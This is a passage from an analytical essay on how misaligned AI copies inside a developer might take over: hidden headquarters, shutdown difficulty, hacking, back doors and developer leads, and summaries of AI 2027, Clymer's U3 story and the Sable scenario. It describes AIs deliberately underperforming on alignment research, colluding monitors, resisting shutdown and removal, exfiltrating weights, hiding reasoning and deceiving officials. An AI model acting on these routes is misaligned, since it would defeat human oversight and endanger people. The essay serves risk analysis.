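- They could recruit people to buy property and rent servers, and pay them with valuable inventions or instructions for making money. The headquarters would officially belong to those people, so the authorities might not notice it.
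- If they already operated a lot of drones and other weapons, they could defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government to help defend it.

AI copies that controlled their developer would already have its server farm, which could serve as a headquarters. Karnofsky expects a headquarters to grow by earning money and buying more computing power and factories. Eventually its weapons and human allies might make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. People would see AIs gathering resources and sometimes behaving unethically, but could still disagree about how serious the threat was. Once the headquarters was strong enough to attack, AIs elsewhere could join in, including some that people were relying on for defence.

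Karnofsky calls this "necessarily speculative". The AIs would be most exposed while moving from a hidden server farm to a defended territory, because factories are much harder to hide than software. But an AI company that built more data centres and invested in robots would look like an ordinary AI company.

Governments might also build the headquarters. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* predicts that the United States and China will compete so fiercely over AI that each might move its research to secure sites, like the American national laboratories for nuclear research. These sites would have their own power supplies and defences against missiles and hackers, and their staff might be very isolated. Misaligned AIs there could use these defences to avoid oversight, without having to persuade anyone to build them.

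### A world with few AIs

Karnofsky also considers a world where people restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the computing resources that could run it. AI researcher Carl Shulman describes this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", where the tinder is the computing power that could run human-level AI but doesn't. A single AI could hack into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, recruit a few human allies and start earning money to rent more servers. To outsiders, the operation might look like a group of people renting servers for financial trading.

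Under the earlier assumptions about Karnofsky's human-level AI, one H100 chip could run between half a copy and three copies. At an invented rental price of $2 an hour per chip, each copy would cost roughly $6,000 to $35,000 a year. Many skilled professionals earn more than that, so a copy that found paid remote work could cover its own costs and help the AI spread by paying for other copies.

A developer that kept the first human-level AI to itself would create much the same situation, since everybody else's chips would be running weaker software. But the AI would have to get its weights out of the company, unless it used the company's own data centres as its headquarters. It would also need chips that nobody else wanted. Developers in 2026 are buying chips as fast as they can, and an AI that had to outbid them would grow more slowly. If the first human-level AI needed ten times as much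 compute as Karnofsky assumed, each copy would cost ten times as much, and many copies could no longer earn enough to cover their cost.

### Switching the AIs off

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that an off switch works only if people identify the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating an even greater hazard. A captured developer's machines would be fairly easy to find at first, because large data centres are hard to miss. Recognising the danger would be harder if the AIs controlled the evidence. Shutting the data centres down could also cut off hospitals, businesses and government departments that relied on the company's models, so officials might want more proof than they had.

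The AIs would be harder to shut down if they spread. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI that runs only in data centres is relatively straightforward, but it is doubtful whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. The last resorts the paper suggests for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. A government would have to be very sure of the threat before using such measures on its own country.

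People wouldn't necessarily have to destroy every copy of the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates containment, which takes away an AI's ability to operate freely, from the later work of eliminating it. The paper uses the term "survival dependencies" for the things an AI needs to keep going. An AI needs more of them to operate globally than to survive in one region, so authorities might break up a worldwide operation and still leave copies running somewhere. A few copies on a rented server would be far from controlling the world, but they could start growing again if nobody found them.

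It is also unclear who would give the order. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow if they wanted to, and how far AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. It also warns that a misaligned AI might break into the off switch and use it to shut down other AI systems. Copies that controlled one developer could use such a switch to disable the rivals most able to fight them.

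The AIs would depend on people to keep their servers running, because the electricity, cooling and replacement parts would come from an economy that people mostly run. If the AIs crippled that economy before they had robots to replace its workers, their servers would soon start to fail. A misaligned AI would therefore have a strong reason to avoid open conflict for years, which would give people more time to discover it but make the evidence less obvious.

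### Money, hacking, customers and allies

The developer would already be earning money legally, and Karnofsky suggests that its AIs could make much more from financial trading and new technology. Trading profits would be limited, because a million copies looking for the same mispriced shares would quickly use up the opportunity. Inventions take time to sell because, as *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* points out, a company has to refine a design, manufacture it, test it, get regulators' approval and find customers, while competitors lobby against it. The developer could raise money sooner by borrowing against its inventions or selling shares. Investors already put enormous sums into AI companies, so money is probably one of the smaller obstacles.

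Hacking would give the AIs access to things they couldn't buy. Karnofsky thinks AIs might take control of people's weapons if they greatly outnumbered the humans working on cybersecurity and could coordinate with the AIs helping those humans. The attack on Hugging Face showed how fast agents can spread through another company's machines. But breaking into a system is easier than keeping control of it. Once the owners noticed, they could disconnect the machines and restore them from backups. A takeover that relied on hacking would therefore have to disable many systems at once, including the ones people would use to respond.

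The AIs could also extend their control through the developer's products. Amodei notes that some AI companies have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people and could use their products to influence them. Copies could add a hidden instruction to a model that customers used for security or government work, as Ngo feared, or help manufacturers build robots with back doors that let the AIs take control. The main risk for the AIs is discovery, because millions of users would be unintentionally testing the product, and one proven back door could send customers to a rival and investigators to the company. A flaw that only a secret signal activated would be much harder to find, but the AIs could not use it often without revealing it.

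For physical work, the AIs could use existing machines or hire people. Amodei doubts that they would need bodies, since people already often act on behalf of others they have never met. A builder asked to put up a warehouse for a well-known AI company would see nothing suspicious to report, while an employee inside the company might report a strange request. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. This could gain them far more than hiring a builder, but a leader who went to the police could expose the plan.

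### A government that depends on the developer

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI might hold off its government by lobbying fiercely, warning that interference would damage the economy, fighting antitrust cases in court and trying to make officials rely too heavily on its services. Misaligned AIs could do all of this through the company's usual lawyers and lobbyists. They would need the government to leave the data centres alone, but not to share their goals.

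A friendly government would also protect the AIs from other countries. China, for example, could not switch off an American data centre without attacking the United States, and the American government might defend the company without knowing who controlled it.

However, a government has good reason to intervene before a company becomes so powerful because, as Forethought points out, the company's growing industrial strength could be turned into military power. Officials have already acted quickly over a less dangerous model. The United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release because of the model's hacking abilities (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*). But officials might not act as quickly against a model that was still inside the company, or one their own departments depended on.

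### Weapons and factories

If the AIs could not win over a government, they might try to defeat it. A state facing conquest could threaten to use nuclear weapons, but Amodei isn't confident that this would deter very powerful AI. Such an AI might find ways to locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over so gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, that there was never a clear moment to respond. Amodei acknowledges that these methods may not be feasible, and he has in mind AI much more capable than the human-level copies that most of the takeover argument is about.

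*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, is more sceptical about what such "wonder-weapons" could achieve. It argues that even a state that fully disarmed an enemy with a cyberattack would face important limits on turning military power into the political results it wants. An army can win every battle and still fail to govern. Failing to govern would be a serious problem for AIs that needed people to keep the power stations running, but less of one if robots could do the work and the AIs didn't care whether people obeyed them.

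So a great deal depends on how quickly AIs could build robots and factories. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates this from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A modern economy grows slowly partly because it cannot manufacture workers. If robots did all the work, the economy could reinvest nearly everything it produced. Binder finds that such an economy could double its output in about a year using 2017 production methods, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays.

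The start would be much slower, because the economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. A headquarters would be most vulnerable during those years, because it would have valuable data centres but few factories, and its opponents would control most of the world's industry. Binder's estimate assumes no improvement in technology, so better technology could shorten this period.

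Forethought asks what it would take for a single company to outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, followed by more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its factories, machines, buildings and so on. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, far too much to buy. Suppose the company starts with $1 trillion and its factories build more factories:

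$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The company would overtake the rest of the world after nine doublings. If each took a month, this could happen within nine months, perhaps before rivals caught up in AI. Forethought expects doublings to be slower just after AI first matches people at most work, at about a year each. At that rate, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if the rest of the world didn't grow at all. Forethought later added that a rapid burst of software progress might have given the company much better AI by then, which makes faster doublings more plausible. It concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably won't.

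Other countries would also have to let it happen. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks that even a small nation could do so with a head start of years, or maybe months, provided that nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong blockade. A company would be easier to blockade than a nation. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* notes that the lithography machines made by the Dutch company ASML, which print the circuits on chips, would become more valuable as AI improved. Japan and South Korea are also strong in industries that AI companies rely on. Even if copies of an AI in an American data centre could design a better chip in an afternoon, they might wait years for somebody to make it.

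### How long a lead lasts

The AIs would have to do much of this before another developer's AI caught up. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* assumes that the first developer of human-level AI would have a practical monopoly for six months to two years. Recent leads have been much shorter. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months.

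These figures may understate the lead a company's internal models give it, because outsiders mostly test models that developers have chosen to share. But rivals have unreleased models too, so the gap between the best internal systems may be no larger than the gap between public ones.

What a lead is worth depends on what is growing, as a simple calculation shows if both developers improve at the same constant rate:

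| What is growing | Advantage from a seven-week lead | Advantage from a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, doubling every six months | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Software efficiency, doubling every month | 3 times | 16 times |
| Factory output, doubling every year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

A seven-week lead could be valuable to AI copies trying to break into computers, but it would hardly help them build an army. Binder calculates that a two-year lead would give a country four times its rival's production, but no developer has had a lead anywhere near that long since Epoch AI's count began.

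Automated research could widen or narrow the gap between developers. In Eth and Davidson's model, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Suppose two developers follow the same path seven weeks apart, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days. When the second developer starts, the first's software is about three times as efficient. At r = 1.2, this ratio grows to about five by the end of the first developer's fourth month. At r = 0.7, it shrinks to about 1.4 by the end of the first developer's tenth month. A rival could also catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods, which this calculation does not include.

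Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", in which the leader uses each generation of AI to build the next and becomes hard to catch. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tests a similar idea for the research organisation RAND, using thousands of simulations of two competing economies, one of which has a head start in AI of between three months and two years. The follower eventually catches up in about 20% of runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mainly widens the gap. When investment can adjust quickly, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one.

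These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma draws the strength of technological self-reinforcement evenly from a range in which more than three fifths of the values are positive, so a lead in technology reinforces itself in most runs. Such runs account for 96% of those that reach the 100-fold gap. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and never escapes control. Still, it shows how slowly even an extreme advantage might build up. When a lead in technology does reinforce itself, the gap takes about ten years on average to reach 100-fold. Sytsma gives construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres, which even a highly capable AI running in a data centre could do little to shorten at first.

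A follower also gains a lot by acting early. In one set of simulations, the follower waits until the leader has five times its income, then cuts off some of the leader's access to chips and supplies. With moderate restrictions, this prevents the 100-fold gap in 68% of the runs where advances in technology don't speed up further advances, but in only 6% of the runs where they do. People facing a captured developer might also not know that they were in a contest.

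### Rival developers' AIs

A rival seven weeks behind would have AI that is almost as capable, probably running on a similar scale. That AI could search for back doors, defend computer networks and examine unusual purchases by the captured company. Amodei thinks defences against powerful AI will work only if the defenders have comparable AI, so a short lead is helpful if the rival's AI is on people's side.

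Karnofsky hopes for something like this. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he describes a world in which safe AIs keep dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them, much as law-abiding people do with criminals. Safe AIs would help work out which systems were dangerous and persuade people to stop them. Developers would have to let others measure their AI, and authorities would have to stop any AI whose developer refused. A captured developer could agree to the measurements and then try to cheat on them, which would be easier if it had helped design the tests.

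The other developers' AIs may be misaligned too. Companies train their models in similar ways, and agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside systems without permission. But AIs with similar faults don't necessarily share a goal. Two misaligned AIs built by rival companies might compete for control of the same chips, and they would have little reason to trust each other. Agents from different companies did not work together against people in any of the incidents described earlier. An AI that discovered a rival's plot might even report it to improve its own chances, and people would have to decide whether to believe it.

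## Published scenarios in which takeover starts inside a developer

In three detailed scenarios from 2025, a takeover starts inside an AI company. These are *AI 2027*, a story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, and the story of an AI called Sable in a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Clymer's story, a rival company's AI reports the plot, but officials dismiss the warning because companies that have fallen behind have a strong incentive to call the leader reckless.

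Writing a takeover scenario requires deciding what happens at each step, so readers can see where the AI succeeds because it has many copies with access to the developer's systems, and where it succeeds only because the scenario makes it much more intelligent than people. A scenario can't show that a takeover is likely.

### AI 2027 up to the vote

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. A team led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

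AI 2027 uses a multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier leaves out gains from adding chips, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of normal AI progress.

| Model | In use from | Research multiplier | Copies | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
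| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | 1.5, later 2 | Not given | 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Thousands | None |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, rising to 10 by June | 200,000, later 250,000 | A cheaper, weaker version in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | 300,000 | None |
| Agent-5 (race ending only) | November 2027 | Not given | 400,000 | 2028 |

In "AI 2027", the fictional developer OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors catch up with its previous model. It withholds Agent-2 because it wants to focus on using the model for research, and because tests show that the model could probably hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the British government's AI institute before deployment, but the agreement covered only external deployment, so the institute is not told about Agent-2. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's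 weights in February 2027.

Agent-3 results from two breakthroughs. The first lets the model reason in long strings of numbers, called "neuralese", instead of words that people can read. The second is a training cycle in which OpenBrain uses a lot of compute to get better answers from the model, trains it to produce equally good answers quickly, and repeats the process. The 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 1.5 million programmers, but OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. By June, most of the human staff can't usefully contribute, although research would still slow by half if they all left.

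Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting. It does what looks good to OpenBrain and is honest only about what the company can check. Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Individual copies don't mind being switched off, because it happens all the time in their work, but the collective tries to protect itself, much as a human organisation does when its members come and go.

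The Agent-4 collective does most of its work well, but deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. It also plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4, and Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back. Probes designed to detect thoughts about deception also go off, though they are prone to false alarms.

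In *AI 2027*, the safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and a whistleblower leaks its memo to the *New York Times*. The government responds by joining company leaders on an Oversight Committee. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind.

### Two endings

In the race ending of "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and a few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, and OpenBrain uses older models to monitor it. Of these, only Agent-4 can follow Agent-5's work, and it is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 reads the company's messages and learns what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee.

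Over the next few months, Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. It convinces the American military that China is building powerful new weapons, while the Chinese AI gives Beijing the same warning about the United States. Both governments let their AIs run fast-growing industrial zones full of robots.

In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about everyone but in fact serves the goals of the two misaligned AIs that designed it. Rival AIs have little reason to trust each other, and the scenario solves this problem by replacing them both, so that neither has to rely on the other's promises. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

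In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so half a million of them have to communicate in English over Slack. Researchers then isolate earlier versions of the model and ask each one the same detailed questions about its work. The versions can't coordinate their lies, and the contradictions give OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

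Closing the official channel might not be enough with real agents, because OpenAI's agents set up a new message board within days of losing their first one.

OpenBrain goes back to models that reason in readable English. The first, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning. It speeds up research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president has its American rivals sell it most of their compute, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

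In April 2028, a chain of safer models leads to an aligned superintelligence, an AI much better than the best people at every intellectual task. By then the human researchers can't keep up, and AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. People remain in control, though a small committee holds most of that control. The slowdown gives people time to align one generation of models properly, but they still have to trust that generation to align the next.

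### Clymer's U3

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) tells a faster and more violent story. By October 2025, a model called U3 is writing almost all of the code at OpenMind, the fictional company that trained it. Soon U3 is choosing and running most experiments by itself, and employees look at 1% of them at most. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, includes a reading of the story and an interview with Clymer.

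The staff have reasons to worry. Early in training, U3 produces impressive but fake graphs and tampers with the machines that calculate its score. Researchers spend months training this behaviour away, and some suspect they have only hidden it. U3 also stops reasoning in words because its notes become too long to be useful on complex tasks.

Some OpenMind employees make a more general argument. If each step of a model's thinking has a small chance of permanently changing its goals, they will probably change if the model thinks for long enough. For illustration, if the chance were one in a million per step, the probability of a change over a million steps would be about 63%. The argument depends on bad changes being permanent, but training could correct them. OpenMind's lie detectors find nothing, its closest American competitors are four months behind, and the company carries on.

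U3 begins this phase as the equivalent of 1,000 top researchers working at ten times human speed. Within weeks it reaches 100 times the speed of human experts. It has been hiding its goals all along and acts on them in March 2026.

OpenMind has been staging fake rebellions to check whether copies of U3 would report them, so a copy has reason to treat any invitation to plot as a test. U3 proves to other copies that its messages are real by including facts no human would guess or strategies no human would think of. Human-level copies would find it much harder to prove this, so OpenMind's test might have worked against them.

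U3 then hides malicious software in OpenMind's code and in the firmware of its chips. It controls the results of every experiment, so it can make good methods for reading its thoughts look worthless and bad ones look like breakthroughs. U3 estimates that people would need almost six months to remove the malicious software, a delay OpenMind is unlikely to accept with competitors so close.

OpenAI regained control of its research machines much faster in July 2026, but its agents had not spent months preparing to resist removal. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Clymer predicted that a report that agents had compromised a company's whole research cluster would get far more public attention than a whistleblower who was simply frightened.

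U3 also handled OpenMind's security. It stops protecting the company and lets an Israeli informant take a compressed copy of U3's weights. U3 is soon running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres, and it gets onto the internet from a Russian server. The escaped copies earn money and assemble the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips, about 0.6% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. They leave most of the heavy computing to the copies still inside OpenMind.

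In mid-2026, U3 uses forged intelligence and a fake military order to start a war between the United States and China. It then releases engineered diseases. Some are based on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, and people would have no immunity to them. U3 recruits survivors to build its factories. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's population is alive. U3 eventually keeps the remaining people in comfortable glass domes because it still has a trace of concern for them.

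### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the third story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, it begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced reasoning model. Sable can remember what it learns and doesn't reason in human language. It also has what Galvanic's scientists call a "parallel scaling law", meaning that it performs better the more machines it runs on at once. This makes Sable closer to a single mind than to the large workforces of copies in the other two stories.

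A company called Galvanic sets its AI, Sable, to work on difficult mathematics problems. Sable realises that it could get more of what it wants if it were free of the company, and gets a copy of itself out. The escaped AI hides on other people's computers, raises money and finds people to help it. It later releases an engineered disease, and people give AI more and more computing power in the hope of finding treatments. Near the end, Sable becomes superintelligent and humanity dies out.

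Galvanic takes more precautions than one might expect, including having other AIs supervise Sable and using honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a reckless company might have made readers think Sable won only because the authors were cynical about AI developers. They expect the most reckless real companies to be considerably worse than Galvanic.

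A video retelling of the story makes Sable more like existing AI. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the video's makers dropped Sable's long-term memory for simplicity. They argue that the danger doesn't necessarily require major new designs, and that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. If so, the story doesn't depend on Sable's unusual features, but Galvanic would have had more experience with similar models and more chances to notice how they misbehave.

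### Where the stories bring in superintelligence

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer's story | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that starts the plot | Agent-4, already better than any person at AI research | U3, at first similar to a top researcher but ten times faster | A new reasoning model, not yet superintelligent |
| Copies | 300,000 at about 50 times human speed | Equivalent to 1,000 top researchers | One AI running across many machines |
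| Access it uses | Its successor's design, the company's security and internal messages | Code, chip software, security and safety experiments | Galvanic's computers |
| When people lose control | After the October 2027 vote, with little hope left beyond December | March 2026, when U3 takes over the data centres | When a copy escapes from Galvanic |
| Route to the wider world | Government advice, then robot factories | Stolen weights, hidden servers, war and disease | Hidden servers, human helpers and disease |
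| What might have stopped it | Separating the copies and shutting Agent-4 down | Readable reasoning, or a pause when staff first became suspicious | Better internet security and checks on orders for DNA |
| When superintelligence arrives | December 2027, before the AI gains real power over the government | Before U3 takes over the data centres | Near the end, after Sable has spread |

In *AI 2027*, the AI population closest to human level is Agent-3. It has more than 200,000 copies and broad access, and the developer's staff can barely follow its work, but it never attempts a takeover. The attempt begins with a successor that Agent-3 helps build, which is already superhuman at research and able to seize control. The scenario therefore illustrates the early premises of the takeover argument well, but gives much less support to the idea that human-level copies could seize control themselves.

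*AI 2027* suggests that Agent-5's rise in Washington would make sense even if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems reasonable for winning officials' trust. But Agent-5 can lobby freely only because it has already defeated the monitoring and inherited Agent-4's goals, and both of those required superhuman technical skill.

U3 develops its hidden goals before it is superintelligent, but it waits to act on them. By the time it takes over OpenMind's data centres, it thinks around 100 times as fast as people and understands most subjects better than they do. Clymer interrupts the story to complain about writing a character so much more capable than himself, and says he didn't want to rely on a "super intelligence of the gaps" to explain how U3 wins. The later steps of the takeover still depend heavily on U3's superintelligence, especially the creation within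 a few months of mirror life, which human researchers in 2024 thought was at least a decade away.

Sable gets furthest without superintelligence. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They could instead have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and skipped almost directly to superintelligence. They compare such a leap to the public learning about the atomic bomb in August 1945. The comparison illustrates secrecy better than speed, because thousands of people had spent years building the bomb.

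Sable's story supports the claim that an AI could begin a takeover before becoming superintelligent. It is less relevant to mass internal deployment because Sable leaves Galvanic early, and its power while there comes from running on many machines rather than from doing most of the company's research.

None of the stories has human-level copies take over a company and then the world on their own. In *AI 2027* and Clymer's story, the copies mainly speed up research until a much more capable AI exists. If the software feedback loop is weak, or human-level copies can't produce a superhuman successor quickly, these two plots stall while staff still have a reasonable chance of noticing a problem and switching the AI off.

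All three stories also depend on AI that reasons in a form people can't read. *AI 2027* says that if the first AIs to automate research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down what they were trying to do, but internal models have reportedly hidden their reasoning, which is a reason not to count on other AIs doing the same.

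### What the authors claim for their stories

Clymer told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 40%, and the chance of AI broadly competitive with humans within a year at about 30%. He calls the story his "worst nightmare" and says it isn't a prediction, because he expected slower progress and AI that was easier to control. He also expected serious safety work to be fairly effective, and thought the world would probably contain both aligned and misaligned systems. The story's timetable has proved far too fast.

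The foreword to *AI 2027* says that "much of this is guesswork". The forecasts up to the end of 2026 mostly extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and test results, whereas the later ones depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. According to *AI 2027*, the changes it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence in that year than its authors had. In 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI that could do almost any intellectual job, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. In July 2025, they revised their forecasting model, which moved its median a year and a half later. In December, they replaced a graph after finding a mistake in how they had made its curve.

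They have also graded the scenario against events. They judged that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later estimates put it at 70% to 90%. A simple calculation shows what this would mean for dates. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, 32 months after publication:

32 months ÷ 0.65 ≈ 49 months

At 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive around May 2029, and at 70% to 90%, between spring 2028 and early 2029. These dates assume that the ratio stays the same, which is doubtful because most of the scenario's acceleration is still to come. A weak feedback loop could delay superintelligence much longer, even if the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were nearly right.

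Accuracy about the pace of AI progress is also weak evidence about whether a model like Agent-4 would scheme. The scenario may have been too optimistic about how early AI agents would behave and too pessimistic about how well AI could hide. It describes Agent-2 as mostly aligned and includes no large break-in by AI agents in 2026. Real agents attacked outside companies that year, but they did so clumsily and wrote down their reasons. If that pattern continues, a real developer would get more and earlier warnings than OpenBrain does, although it could miss several of them, as OpenAI did.

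The authors never meant either ending as advice. In July 2026, their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a separate proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power would remove *AI 2027*'s starting situation, in which one company is well ahead of the rest.

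### Criticism of the plots

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) argues that this situation already looks unlikely, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In its alternative story, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, which is closer to the seven-week median lead in Epoch AI's figures.

A smaller lead would affect the committee's vote in ways that are hard to predict. OpenBrain would be more likely to lose first place if it paused, so its leaders would have more reason to keep using Agent-4. But rivals' models would be nearly as capable and could help check Agent-4's work, which Agent-3 is too weak to do properly. A takeover of OpenBrain alone would also be less decisive. *AI 2027* invites alternatives like this one and disclaims any particular attachment to its own version.

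*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* also questions whether OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down as easily as it does in the slowdown ending. The objection is fair on the scenario's own terms, because Agent-4 handles the company's cybersecurity and has plenty of time to anticipate the vote, yet it lets OpenBrain lock its memory and interrogate its earlier versions. Agent-4 might have judged that resisting would prove the safety team right, but an AI facing shutdown has little to lose by resisting. If Agent-4 would have resisted, the committee's last good chance to stop it was before the vote, when the evidence against it was even weaker.

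Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, describes the Sable scenario in *Book Review* as a "sci-fi story" that Yudkowsky and Soares offer as just one example of how disaster might happen. If it is only an example, objections to particular steps don't defeat the book's argument, because another route might still work. But an example also adds little evidence of its own, and a reader who doubts that AI would want to escape has to look for the reasons elsewhere in the book.

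In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some obstacles could matter, such as governments requiring DNA laboratories to check what they are producing, or a huge effort to secure the internet, which would leave an AI fewer places to hide. Both measures would work outside the developer, so they could also slow U3, which needs hidden servers and engineered diseases. They would do much less against Agent-5, which stays in OpenBrain's data centres and gets most of its power from people who choose to give it.

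## Takeover from inside a developer compared with takeover after public release

Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gets most of its power from officials who come to rely on it. In other scenarios, companies, governments and armies all over the world adopt AI because it is useful and come to rely on it before any AI attempts a takeover. The systems turn against people once they run much of the economy. This is the public-first path, whereas on the internal-first path the attempt begins among copies of an AI working for their own developer.

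### How the public-first path works

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a path to takeover after public release in *What failure looks like* (2019). It starts with a problem that doesn't require AIs to plot. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, because a system can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. It is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. As AI makes more decisions, the measurements become worse guides to the real aims. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, and companies increase profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Many people sense that something is wrong, but they are getting richer, and any country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

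Christiano then adds systems that seek influence for themselves. These would do well in training, since scoring well is a way to gain influence. Giving more power to systems that seem honest also rewards systems that only pretend to be. In his scenario, such systems mostly make themselves useful for years. Occasionally one fails badly and people fix the problem, for instance after an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. He worries that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to act.

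Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes some systems to fail, and the failures spread. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from behaving well. The takeover could also happen quietly. For example, a general might give an order and discover that the automated army ignores it.

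This requires less coordination than Karnofsky assumes, because each system can respond separately to the same crisis. But it requires influence-seeking to be common among AI systems, and Christiano says he doesn't know how common it would be. Carl Shulman objected in a comment that the essay's wording led readers to imagine a takeover without robot armies, even though any effective army would be robotic by then.

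Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives another reason people would lose track. Today, someone who applies AI to a new field usually has to understand that field quite well. Once AI does that job too, there may be nobody who understands how the system works in practice.

### Where the paths divide

Karnofsky's default scenario, in his Cold Takes essay, begins with copies of an AI working inside its developer, and AI later spreads into corporate decision-making, vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. Ngo reverses the order, with weaker AI already in wide use before the danger begins inside one company.

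The two paths differ mainly in when the AI acts. Developers have their models before the public does, so a model that takes over after release either couldn't do so earlier or chose to wait. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of succeeding inside the company and a 30% chance after release. If it has a 50% chance of being released with its goals intact, waiting gives it a 15% chance overall, so it waits. If the company becomes more cautious and that 50% falls to 25%, waiting gives it only a 7.5% chance, and it does better by acting inside the company. Withholding more models could therefore make an early attempt more likely, though that attempt would be less likely to succeed than one after release.

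The paths differ in several other ways:

| | Inside the developer | After public release |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Perhaps hundreds of thousands | Millions or more, from several developers |
| Access | Research code, chips and the training of later models | Whatever each customer connects |
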